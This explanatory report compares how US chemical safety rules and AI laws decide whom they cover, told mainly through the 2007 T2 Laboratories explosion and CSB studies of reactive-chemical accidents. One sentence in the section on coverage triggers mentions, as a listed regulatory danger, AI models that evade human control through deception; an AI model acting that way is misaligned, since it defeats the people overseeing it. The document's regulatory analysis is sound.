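# Catastrophic accidents at small chemical firms and AI rules aimed at the largest developers

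## How safety rules decide which companies they cover

In December 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories, a Florida chemical maker with 12 employees, killed four people and injured 32. Neither of the two main US rules for preventing chemical disasters covered the process that exploded. Some US laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply their main safety duties only to the largest developers, which could leave a similar gap.

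A rule's coverage trigger is the fact that decides whether the rule applies. It can be a fact about a company, a site, a substance or an AI model, such as the number of pounds of chlorine at a plant or the amount of computing used to train a model. The choice of trigger matters as much as the content of the rule, because a company that never meets the trigger does not have to follow the rule.

### What the chemical rules require

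Process Safety Management (PSM) is a standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. It applies to a "process", meaning any use, storage, manufacture or handling of certain dangerous chemicals above set amounts. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements*, the standard has 14 elements. Most of them are meant to make the employer work out how the process could go badly wrong before it does.

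The current legal text, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, first requires employers to write down what they know about their chemicals, including how they react, how stable they are when heated and what happens if the wrong ones are mixed. A team with engineering expertise and at least one employee who knows the process then carries out a process hazard analysis, which examines what could fail, what the safeguards are and what would happen if they failed too. The team must revisit the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also write procedures for normal operation and emergency shutdown, and train operators in them, with a refresher at least every three years. Under "management of change", anyone who wants to alter the chemicals, equipment or procedures must first set out the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety.

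The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the second rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP). Congress wanted PSM to protect workers and RMP to protect people who live nearby, but the two overlap heavily. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview*, a site under RMP must assess the worst release it could cause, compile a five-year accident history, run a prevention program and plan for emergencies. It must send the resulting plan to EPA and resubmit it every five years. Local fire and police departments can use the plan to prepare. A site's duties depend on which of three program levels it falls into.

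EPA expanded the RMP rule in 2024, but its February 2026 proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change several of the additions, including the provisions on analysing safer technology. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), called the changes substantially deregulatory and expected a final rule before the end of the year.

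OSHA and EPA enforce their own rules. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, investigates why accidental chemical releases happened when they involve a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. It does this whether or not anybody broke a rule, so its reports are especially useful for accidents that fell outside PSM and RMP. The CSB cannot issue fines or write regulations, but it can recommend changes to companies, industry bodies and regulators, and it has done so more than 1,000 times since it began work in 1998. The Trump administration has moved to eliminate the CSB, as Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, though the board was still publishing findings in August 2026.

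### The terms that AI rules use

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations).

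A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Several laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a threshold that recurs in US rules. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run thousands of chips side by side. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written when these definitions were new, put the cost of such a training run at more than 100 million dollars.

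Lawmakers like compute thresholds because they can check how much compute a developer used. Developers can also estimate their compute before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can become unreliable. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that its drafters meant to cover.

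Two common practices also make a developer's spending a less reliable guide to what it can do. A small company can start from an open-weight model, which someone else paid to train and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the whole training run.

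### The kinds of coverage trigger

The simplest trigger is an amount. PSM applies to a process holding 1,500 pounds of chlorine, while RMP applies only above 2,500 pounds. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the thresholds in OSHA's comparison are 250 and 10,000 pounds. The lower PSM thresholds make some sense, since a leak too small to reach the neighbours can still kill someone standing next to the valve. AI rules use the amount of computation used in training as a similar threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that amount.

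Chemical thresholds depend on a list of named hazards. RMP covered 77 toxic and 63 flammable chemicals, plus some explosives, when the CSB described it in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). PSM has a different list. Hydroxylamine, for example, is on OSHA's PSM list but not on EPA's RMP list. In AI, the broader of the two definitions in Executive Order 14110 also listed specific dangers, such as a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, or one that can evade human control through deception. A list makes it clear to companies whether they are covered, but it leaves out any hazard its drafters did not think to include.

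Testing for a dangerous property gets around part of that problem. PSM also covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid, which it defines as any liquid with a flash point below 100°F (37.8°C). The flash point is the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. There are exceptions, notably for fuel that a workplace burns itself and for some liquids in unpressurised tanks. Similarly, regulators applying the EU's AI Act can judge a model by benchmarks and other technical tests, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold. The weakness of any such trigger is that it can miss dangers the chosen property doesn't measure. A liquid's flash point, for example, doesn't show how violently it might react with something else in the same vessel.

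The AI debate centres on company size as a trigger for coverage, but the two chemical rules barely use it. An archived EPA page, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*, states that RMP binds "companies of all sizes" that use the relevant substances. PSM has no test of staff numbers or revenue either. Its closest equivalent is an exemption for remote facilities where nobody is permanently stationed, which depends on whether workers are there to be hurt, not on the size of their employer. A firm with 12 employees faces the same thresholds as one with 12,000. Several US AI laws and bills, by contrast, single out a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a frontier model and also exceeds a money threshold, usually 500 million dollars in yearly revenue.

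When a law joins two triggers with "or", it covers more companies than either trigger would alone, and when it joins them with "and", it covers fewer. The US Process Safety Management (PSM) standard does both, since it applies to a listed chemical in sufficient quantity or a flammable one in sufficient quantity. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, switched from "or" to "and" during drafting. The version that the state senate passed in May of that year covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or models that could be expected to perform as well as those had in 2024. The second trigger was meant to catch capable models that needed less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that trigger and required instead that the training also cost more than 100 million dollars. At 2024 prices the cost test excluded nothing,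 because 10^26 FLOP cost more than that anyway, but as computing got cheaper, it would have exempted more and more models above the compute threshold. Adding a revenue test to a compute test can likewise remove developers from coverage but never add one.

### The general duty clause

The broadest trigger is a general duty clause, which requires everyone in a wide class to keep a workplace or site safe, regardless of which chemicals they hold or how much. US law has two such clauses that matter for chemical plants.

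The *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty covers the employer's own employees, so it doesn't directly protect people in the building next door. A clause that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990 covers them. It requires the owners of sites with extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the damage if a release happens. EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that the clause applies to any amount of these substances, so a company that cuts its stock below the Risk Management Program threshold must still comply.

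So the law still applies in a coverage gap, meaning a serious hazard that no specific preventive rule covers, but a general duty is much weaker than PSM. According to EPA, the clause is not a regulation, and nobody can check compliance against a set of requirements or a filed plan. A company has to work out what the duty means for it from industry codes and past accidents in its sector, and a small company may not know where to look. OSHA's version is also limited to "recognized" hazards, which either the employer or its industry must already know about. An employer's ignorance is no excuse if its industry knows of the hazard, but the clause does little about a hazard that the whole industry has overlooked.

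None of the AI definitions described above creates a duty of this kind. The closest equivalent is ordinary negligence law, under which a developer of any size may have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This liability can encourage caution, but courts impose it only after somebody has been hurt.

### Three failures that look alike

When a small company has a disaster, people tend to say that it "slipped through the cracks", which can mean at least three things: that no specific rule applied (the coverage gap), that the company broke a rule that did apply, or that it did not know the hazard existed.

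All three occurred at T2. PSM and RMP did not apply to the process. A separate law required the company to tell emergency planners about the toxic fuel additive it made, but its annual reports omitted the additive. The CSB concluded that the root cause was that T2 did not recognise the danger of a runaway reaction, one that produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it.

A more recent accident helps separate ignorance from the other two, because the company had been told of the hazard. In July 2025 an inspection contractor told the operator of a paper mill in Longview, Washington, that a large chemical tank was "not fit for continued service" because its wall had worn too thin. Two more inspections, in October and February, found the same. The company made none of the recommended repairs and kept using the tank. The tank failed on May 26, 2026, releasing some 900,000 gallons of a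 caustic pulping liquid and killing 11 people. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) bases this account on a CSB update; the board had not yet determined the cause. There may also have been a coverage gap. The liquid, known as white liquor, is mainly a solution of sodium hydroxide and sodium sulfide, and neither appears in OSHA's table of the chemicals that PSM and RMP list. If PSM had applied to the tank, the company would have had to correct the thinning before using the tank further, or take measures to keep it safe until a timely repair.

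These problems need different remedies. Regulators can close a coverage gap by changing the trigger, but when a company breaks a rule that already covers it, the remedy is inspections and penalties. Ignorance of a hazard is harder to fix by law. Wider coverage helps somewhat, because PSM requires employers to carry out a hazard analysis, which might reveal the danger. But a team that does not know what to look for can complete the analysis and still miss it, so an accident at an uncovered firm does not by itself prove that coverage would have prevented it.

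AI developers can fail in the same ways. A model may fall below a law's threshold, or a covered company may disregard the safety plan that the law made it write. The third failure, not knowing what the model can do, could be the most troublesome. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that developers often cannot predict a frontier model's capabilities before they build it, and may not discover them immediately afterward. Large developers face this problem as well as small ones.

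## The 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories

A chemical engineer and a chemist founded T2 Laboratories in 1996 as a solvent-blending business in Jacksonville, Florida, and owned it until the explosion. For the first five years they worked from a warehouse, selling solvents to the printing industry and diluting a fuel additive made by another company. The additive, methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), is a toxic compound that raises the octane rating of gasoline. Blending mostly involves mixing liquids that do not react with one another, whereas the method T2 later used to make MCMT had three reaction steps, all of which gave off heat.

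In 1998 the president of the distributor that bought T2's diluted MCMT asked the owners to consider manufacturing MCMT themselves. The CSB found that both owners had worked in the chemical industry but neither had worked with reactive processes. They took two years to agree, and the distributor's president, a chemist with a doctorate and more than 20 years' experience, then gave them research support and a set of old patents. T2's chemist worked out a three-step method from the patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001.

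In 2001 T2 leased a five-acre site in an area zoned for heavy industry and built a plant there, partly with investors' money. Funds were short, so it refurbished used equipment, including a 2,450-gallon pressure vessel from 1962. Robert Hall, who led the investigation, explained at the public meeting transcribed in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009) that the company went straight from a tabletop reactor to the one that exploded.

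### The early batches

The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during its first step. T2 added cooling to that step and went on to the next batch. In batch 5, the reaction ran away in the same step, and batch 10 also got hotter than expected, though less severely. Each time, the operators brought the temperature down with cooling water. But T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated one, so it had no good way to find the cause of the heating. In May 2004, after batch 11, the engineer wrote to the investors that the plant had started up successfully.

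At batch 42, in July 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, so a runaway reaction in the same vessel could release roughly a third more energy. The CSB found no record that anyone had analysed the change, though it probably altered how much cooling and pressure relief the reactor needed. Demand kept growing, and by December 2007 the plant was making three batches a week.

Hall told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the owners had "normalized that deviation". He compared them with NASA, which kept launching space shuttles after O-ring seals failed on several flights without destroying the shuttle, and then lost Challenger.

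T2's record of 174 batches without an explosion was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. A common statistical rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened is to divide three by the number of tries, which puts the highest plausible chance of an explosion at about 1.7% per batch. At three batches a week, a chance that high would mean more than two explosions a year on average.

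### Why the one-litre tests missed the danger

The chemist reported that he never saw extreme heating in his 110 tests. His small reactor needed occasional heating and no cooling, but the full-scale reactor needed cooling in the same step from the first batch. Much of the difference arose because a larger reactor has less surface area relative to its volume, so it loses heat more slowly.

A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose each litre produces heat at a rate q. The vessel has volume V and wall area A, the mixture is at temperature T, and the coolant or surrounding air is at Tc. If U stands for how easily heat crosses the wall, the temperature holds steady when

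q = U × (A/V) × (T − Tc).

Doubling every length of a vessel multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so each litre has half as much wall through which to lose heat. For vessels of the same shape, surface per litre is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume. T2's reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,270 litres, and the cube root of 9,270 is about 21. The mixture therefore had about one twenty-first as much surface per litre as it would in a one-litre vessel of the same shape.

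If a mixture in the one-litre vessel loses all the heat it produces when it is 5°C warmer than its surroundings, the same mixture in the large vessel, with the same kind of wall and the same surroundings, would need to be 105°C warmer. But a reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. As a rough rule, its rate doubles with every 10°C, while the heat escaping through the wall rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. Past a certain point, the mixture produces heat faster than the wall can carry it away, and the gap keeps widening.

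The factor of 21 shows how much of the flask's natural heat loss disappeared on scaling up, and so how heavily T2's reactor depended on its water jacket. It does not mean that the reactor was cooled 21 times less well than the flask, because the jacket covered its lower three quarters and boiling water removes heat far better than still air does. The two vessels also probably differed in shape.

A chemist can test for this on a small scale, but only with a special cell that loses so little heat that a small sample behaves more like the contents of a large vessel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board ran such tests after the accident, and about 50 grams of material burst a test cell. Hall told the board that about six US laboratories offered the service commercially and that the board's own tests had cost about $125,000. That would have been a lot of money for a company buying second-hand equipment,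 but the board had hired some of the country's leading experts, and a basic screening would presumably have cost less.

### The second reaction

The CSB's tests showed that T2's mixture could react in two ways. The intended reaction, at about 350°F (177°C), involved molten sodium and gave off heat and hydrogen gas. Above about 390°F (199°C), the sodium also began to react with the solvent, much more violently. In a sealed test cell, the temperature rose at up to 2,340°F a minute and the pressure at about 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute.

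T2's operators normally started cooling at about 360°F, only 30°F below the point where the second reaction began. The chemist's test batches had never gone above 380°F (193°C), about 10°F too low to reveal that reaction. The CSB thought the owners probably didn't know it could happen.

The CSB searched the literature and found nothing published on the reactive hazards of making MCMT. It did note that a 1960 patent suggests sodium and the solvent react slightly above T2's normal operating temperature. Patents are a poor source of safety information, because inventors write them to protect a product and have little reason to describe what can go wrong. Still, a reader who already suspected a problem might have noticed the hint.

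Unlike T2, the only other US producer of the additive, Afton Chemical, understood the hazard. Afton had made the additive since the late 1950s, when it was called Ethyl Corporation, and the investigators found no publicly known accidents there. Hall told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that Afton was "fully aware of the behavior of this material".

### One cooling system and a disk set too high

Two pieces of equipment stood between the first reaction and the second, and both had serious weaknesses.

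The first was the cooling jacket. City water entered it through a single control valve and a pipe that also served as the drain. The water boiled and carried heat away as steam. If the supply valve stuck shut, the drain valve stuck open, the pipe clogged or a temperature sensor gave a false reading, the reactor could lose its cooling, with no automatic backup. T2 had another water source on site, but workers would have had to attach hoses by hand. The company did no preventive maintenance on its cooling components and ran them until they broke. The drain valve had already failed during operation at least once since 2006. An earlier version of the operating procedures had told operators what to do if they lost cooling, but the version in use in December 2007 omitted those instructions.

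The other was the rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure to release a vessel's contents before the vessel itself fails. T2 had set its disk to burst at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The CSB calculated that a disk of the same four-inch size set at 75 psig would probably have prevented the disaster.

The lower setting would have helped because a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. If the disk had burst at 75 psig, the liquid would have boiled during the first reaction, and the vapour would have carried heat and unreacted chemicals out through the vent. With the disk set at 400 psig, the mixture stayed in the vessel and kept heating until the second reaction took over. By then, the CSB concluded, a disk of any size set at 400 psig was unlikely to save the reactor. The test results fit this explanation. When the investigators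 ran the normal recipe in cells that could vent into a larger chamber, the pressure peaked below 100 psig. In sealed cells it passed 1,500 psig and the cells burst.

T2's engineer had sized the disk for the hydrogen he expected in normal operation, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone had considered a runaway. Hall added that the setting also reflected the pressures T2 wanted for all three steps, which took place in the same vessel. This part of the account is second-hand, because the people who did the work died in the explosion. If it is right, using one reactor for all three steps was another reason for the high setting, because a disk suited to the first step might have burst during a later one.

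### December 19, 2007

The day operator began batch 175 at about 7:30 a.m. and started heating it at about 11. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to return to the site.

When the engineer arrived, he went to the control room and then out to the reactor. He told a worker that he thought there was going to be a fire and motioned people away. Then he went back into the control room, a small concrete building 50 feet from the reactor. Nobody at T2 seems to have expected an explosion. The rupture disk burst, and people at nearby businesses heard a sound like a jet engine as gas rushed out of the vent. At 1:33, ten minutes after the phone call, the reactor blew apart. According to Hall's presentation to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the pressure inside had reached about 5,000 pounds per square inch, and less than ten seconds had passed since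 the disk opened. This is consistent with the laboratory figures, since at 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute the pressure would climb from 400 to 5,000 in about nine seconds.

The CSB could not establish which part of the cooling system had failed. It settled on insufficient cooling as the cause by ruling out the alternatives. For example, the raw materials came from shipments that T2 had already used successfully, and the cooling system had more than ten times the capacity of the heating system, so leaving the heat on would not have overwhelmed it. Survivors also recalled the operator reporting a cooling problem.

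The explosion killed the engineer, the operator beside him and two workers who were leaving the reactor area. The other owner, sheltered from the blast by a shipping container, had a heart attack but survived. The explosion injured 32 people, including four T2 employees, one of whom spent months in hospital. The CSB counted the other 28 as members of the public working at surrounding businesses, though its survey of those businesses found 27 injured workers. The 28th appears to have been a truck driver making a delivery to T2.

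Investigators estimated from the damage to buildings that the blast was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Debris landed up to a mile away. A 2,000-pound piece of the reactor's three-inch-thick head knocked a railway line out of place and then hit a building about 400 feet from the reactor. The city condemned buildings used by four neighbouring businesses, one of which, a trucking company, never reopened.

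The death toll outside the plant could easily have been higher. The blast destroyed the trucking company's office trailer, 250 feet from the reactor, shortly after the staff had left early for the coming holiday. The explosion injured 31 of the 118 people working within 1,000 feet of the reactor.

### Why neither rule applied

T2 did not use or store any chemical on the list for Process Safety Management (PSM), so the standard could apply only through its flammability test. The reactor held more than 12,000 pounds during the first step, above the 10,000-pound threshold. But a liquid with a flash point of 100°F or more does not count as flammable, and neither does a mixture in which such liquids make up at least 99% of the volume. After the accident, OSHA tested a mixture of the chemicals in the first step and found that it did not meet the definition, so PSM did not cover the step that exploded.

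T2 also kept thousands of gallons of flammable solvents in tanks. A member of the public at the meeting asked whether these would have required the company to do a hazard analysis. Hall answered only about the first step of the MCMT process, which left open whether PSM applied to anything else at T2. Even if T2 had been required to analyse its solvent storage, that might not have led anyone to examine the reactor.

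T2 neither used nor produced anything on the list for EPA's Risk Management Program (RMP), which is meant to prevent accidents. Its product, MCMT, was on a different EPA list, of "extremely hazardous substances" that companies must report to emergency planners and the fire department.

Neither result depended on the company's size. A much larger company making the same mixture in the same reactor would also have been outside both rules.

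The general duty clauses probably still applied, although the CSB's analysis of the regulations does not discuss them. T2 stored thousands of pounds of MCMT, which should have brought it under EPA's clause. It is less clear whether OSHA's clause applied, because it covers only "recognized" hazards. T2 had not recognised this hazard. The only other US producer of MCMT had, but it is debatable whether one company's knowledge amounts to recognition by a two-company industry.

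T2 did not know that it was outside PSM. The company never tested its mixture, and OSHA settled the question only after the explosion. Hall told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that several employees had thought PSM might apply and that the company planned to introduce parts of it at some point. By December 2007, almost four years after the first full-scale batch, it had not done so. This delay weakens the argument that coverage would have saved T2, since some employees already thought they might be covered.

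PSM might still have helped prevent the explosion. It would have required T2 to consider the effects of a cooling failure and to review the increase in batch size before running batch 42. The standard also requires companies to investigate any incident that could have led to a catastrophe, which arguably includes the runaway in batch 5. It requires regular maintenance of process controls too, and these may have included the cooling valves. T2 neglected all of these things, and an inspector, or the fear of one, might have changed that. But PSM would have helped only if T2 had complied with it or a regulator had noticed that it had not.

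### Advice not taken and a chemical not reported

One of T2's paid design consultants told the company that it needed a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process piece by piece and asks what would happen if the temperature, pressure or flow departed from the plan. T2 therefore didn't need a law to learn that it should do the study, but the CSB found no evidence that it ever did one. The CSB thought a thorough study would probably have shown that T2 needed to test the reaction and find the limits of its cooling and pressure relief.

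Another consultant, whose expertise was mainly in environmental law, reviewed the regulations that might apply to the plant. He listed some likely OSHA requirements, such as training and protective equipment, and advised T2 to hire a specialist in OSHA's rules. The CSB found no documents showing that T2 acted on this advice.

The same consultant prepared the company's annual reports to emergency planners, which listed the solvents, the sodium and other raw materials, but not the MCMT. This omission broke a rule that did apply, although it was probably an oversight and not an attempt to hide anything. He had compiled the reports from a list of raw materials that T2 gave him and did not know that the company was making a toxic product.

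The fire department had inspected the site and practised for an accident involving sodium, but because of the omission it did not know about the MCMT. On the day, firefighters found safety data sheets on T2's website and wore full protective clothing and breathing apparatus. About 90 of them fought the fire, and none were hurt. The CSB's investigators had to wait five weeks to enter the centre of the site, because no field test for MCMT was readily available and only one laboratory in the country could analyse the samples.

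The missing report caused no known injuries, and a complete one would not have stopped the explosion. The failure with the hazard study was more important, because a proper study might have prevented the explosion.

### The root cause and the CSB's recommendations

The CSB found one root cause, which was that T2 did not recognise the runaway reaction hazard in its process. The lack of backup cooling and the inadequate pressure relief were contributing causes. Hall pointed out at the meeting that T2 had spent money on protection against the hazards it knew about.

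The owner who died and T2's plant manager were both chemical engineers, and the company had hired two more in 2006 to run the process. But the CSB concluded that they had never learned to look for this kind of danger. It cited a 2006 survey of 180 US chemical engineering departments in which only 11% required students to study process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

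The board therefore aimed its recommendations at universities. It asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the profession's main association, and the accreditation body ABET to work together to add awareness of reactive hazards to the requirements for degree programs. It also asked AIChE to tell its student members about a free safety certificate that included training on runaway reactions.

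The CSB team responded to an explosion outside the safety rules by proposing a change to the engineering syllabus. When board member Gary Visscher asked why the team had chosen education, Hall replied that the CSB kept finding small entrepreneurial companies that did not know about a reactive hazard and were "outside the regulatory environment". The board had already made recommendations to regulators and industry. In 2002, after studying reactive accidents, it had asked OSHA to extend PSM to more reactive hazards, but OSHA had still not done so. Teaching future engineers was a way to reach small companies that the earlier recommendations had missed.

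Wess Wheeler, a member of the public, wanted the CSB to also call for mandatory backup systems. Hall answered that engineering standards already covered backup systems and that OSHA incorporated those standards into its regulations. This answer was not very satisfying for T2, because PSM, the regulation that brings such standards into chemical process design, did not apply to the step that exploded.

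### What changed in the universities

On paper, the main recommendation succeeded. ABET approved new criteria in October 2011. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012), the board's chairman congratulated AIChE on going further than the board had asked, because the change covered process hazards in general and not just reactive ones. The change took effect in autumn 2012, according to the *Student Handbook for Process Safety*. ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* still require chemical engineering students to learn the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes".

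That brief, broad phrase does not mention reactive hazards, and it leaves each university to decide how much to teach. The CSB described the change as requiring "proficiency", a stronger word than any in the clause. ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria* would keep the wording on hazards and add a list of required engineering topics that includes reaction or reactor engineering.

The teaching of process safety has changed slowly. Harding, Harding and Montagna reported in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* that in 2012 only about half of the departments answering a survey offered any course in the subject, required or elective. Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, surveyed 95 institutions in the United States and Canada and found that 44% had a required course, while another 46% had no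 required course but taught the subject as part of others. In 2006, 21% of responding departments had a required course. The CSB's lower figure of 11% for that year seems to count departments that never replied.

Courses on reaction kinetics, where students learn how fast reactions proceed, offer a more telling comparison. Earlier surveys collected by Ford and colleagues show that 25% of departments covered reactivity hazards in those courses in 2010. By 2020, 68% of the courses covered them. That is close to what the CSB had asked for. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the T2 recommendation, because the share of departments with a required safety course was already rising before the new criterion took effect.

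These surveys probably make the teaching of process safety look somewhat better than it is. Different departments replied each time, and in 2023 more than half of the respondents taught process safety themselves. Departments have adopted the certificate program less consistently, and 37% did not require students to take any of its courses. Lecturers complained of crowded degree programs and of colleagues with little experience in industry. One wrote that students "don't know what they don't know", and the same was true at T2.

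Even perfect teaching would have solved only part of the problem. The accreditation change applies to engineers, but a chemist developed T2's process and ran the 110 test batches. The change also does nothing for people who graduated before it, who will be running plants for decades. Accidents of this kind still happen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) reported that in November 2024 a runaway reaction burst a 2,500-gallon reactor at Givaudan's food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. According to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026), the board's chairman said that the company had not recognised the potential for such a reaction and its relief system was not designed to handle one.

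## Gaps left by chemical lists and gaps left by size limits

T2 fell outside the two main federal rules because of the chemicals in its reactor, not because it had only 12 employees. Five years earlier, in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the CSB had reported 167 serious accidents involving reactive hazards in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. A reactive hazard is the danger that chemicals will release heat, gas or pressure by reacting, even if each is manageable on its own. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half of the accidents involved chemicals that neither PSM nor RMP covered.

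### How the CSB counted reactive accidents

The study grew out of an accident at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, owned by Morton International, a large salt and chemical company. On April 8, 1998, a runaway reaction between two chemicals in a 2,000-gallon kettle caused an explosion and fire that injured nine workers. People in a ten-by-ten-block area stayed indoors for up to three hours. According to the CSB's *Justification 2003*, some people wanted new rules for processes like Morton's immediately, while others thought the existing rules were good enough. The board decided to find out how many similar accidents there had been.

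Its investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals, insurers' newsletters and news reports. They looked for sudden events in which an uncontrolled reaction hurt someone, significantly damaged property or the environment, or forced neighbours to leave or stay indoors. They left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives factories and ordinary fires. They also surveyed chemical companies, visited five of them and held a public hearing in Paterson, which OSHA and EPA declined to attend.

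The accidents varied in cause, equipment and industry. Runaway reactions like T2's made up 35%, and another 36% happened because two incompatible chemicals came into contact. Only a quarter involved a reactor. The rest happened in storage tanks, drums, mixers, dryers and other equipment. About 30% of the accidents were outside chemical manufacturing, and nearly 50 of the 167 affected the public.

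The true number of reactive accidents was probably higher than the 167 the CSB found. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of these accidents but did not label them as reactive. EPA had received reports of only a quarter of those between June 1994 and June 1999. The CSB therefore treated its cases as a sample and drew no conclusions about accident rates or trends.

PSM covered the chemicals in 30% of the accidents and did not cover them in 50%. The investigators could not tell in the other 20%. For RMP, the shares were 20% covered, 60% not covered and 20% unknown. So between 50% and 70% of the accidents involved chemicals outside PSM, and between 60% and 80% involved chemicals outside RMP.

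These shares show whether the chemicals involved were on the list, not whether PSM would have covered the process. A plant might have held a listed chemical in too small an amount for the rule to apply, or an unlisted one in a process that PSM covered because of another chemical. The investigators usually did not know the quantities, so the shares could overstate or understate PSM's coverage. They also applied PSM's list to accidents that happened before the standard existed. This was a reasonable way to test the list, but the study therefore did not measure how many companies had escaped a rule then in force.

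Large companies were well represented. The CSB reported that the accidents occurred "across companies of all sizes". Twelve of the accidents killed three or more people each and caused 67 of the 108 deaths. These twelve include accidents at Shell, Merck and BP Amoco plants. The deadliest killed 17 people in 1990 at an ARCO Chemical plant in Channelview, Texas.

### Why a list misses reactive hazards

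OSHA took the reactive chemicals on PSM's list from a 1975 publication by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes. NFPA had rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability. A 4 meant the material could readily explode at normal temperatures and pressures, and a 3 meant it could explode but needed a strong trigger or heating in a closed container. OSHA listed the chemicals rated 3 or 4, which make up 38 of PSM's 137 entries, while EPA listed no chemicals for their reactivity.

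NFPA designed the ratings for firefighters, who need to know quickly whether a burning drum might explode. It told the CSB that the ratings were not enough to base a regulatory list on, because they reflect only one aspect of reactivity. A rating describes how a chemical behaves by itself or with water, not how it behaves when it mixes with another chemical or gets hotter than usual. The publication also covered only 325 chemicals, whereas national and international regulations list more than 200,000.

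Only about 10% of the 167 accidents involved a chemical that NFPA rated 3 or 4. In 36% the chemical had no published rating, and in another 21% it was rated 0, which NFPA gave to materials normally stable even in a fire. Labor unions had asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2. That would have greatly expanded the list, but even listing every chemical rated 1 or higher would have included the chemicals in only about 42% of the accidents.

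A longer list would not solve the problem, because many of the dangers come from combinations. A list of n chemicals has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 52,650 for NFPA's 325 chemicals and about 20 billion for 200,000 chemicals. These counts leave out differences in temperature, concentration and contaminants that speed up the reaction. Most of the pairs are harmless, but no agency could check them all to find the dangerous ones.

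In April 1995, for example, Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, was blending aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite to make a product for recovering gold. NFPA rated the two ingredients 1 and 2, so neither was on PSM's list. Water got into the blender, probably after a mechanical failure, and the mixture began to heat up and give off gas. It ignited while workers were trying to unload it, killing five of them. The company that had ordered the product rated the mixture 3 on its own safety data sheet, which would have been high enough for PSM's list if the rating had come from NFPA.

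Whitehall Leather, a Michigan tannery, had a simpler accident in 1999. A truck driver arrived at night with a load of sodium hydrosulfide. The shift supervisor had only received one chemical on that shift before, so he assumed this was the same one and sent the driver to the wrong tank. The load reacted with the chemical in the tank to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was on PSM's list. Both are ordinary industrial materials, and it would be odd to regulate every site that has one of them as a potential catastrophe.

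Even when PSM applies, it does not explicitly require the hazard analysis team to examine reactive hazards. The team must collect reactivity data, but the standard lets the team decide how much is needed and what to do with it. An employer can use the supplier's safety data sheet if it has the required information, but OSHA warned in 1996 that these sheets do not always describe the dangers of mixing chemicals.

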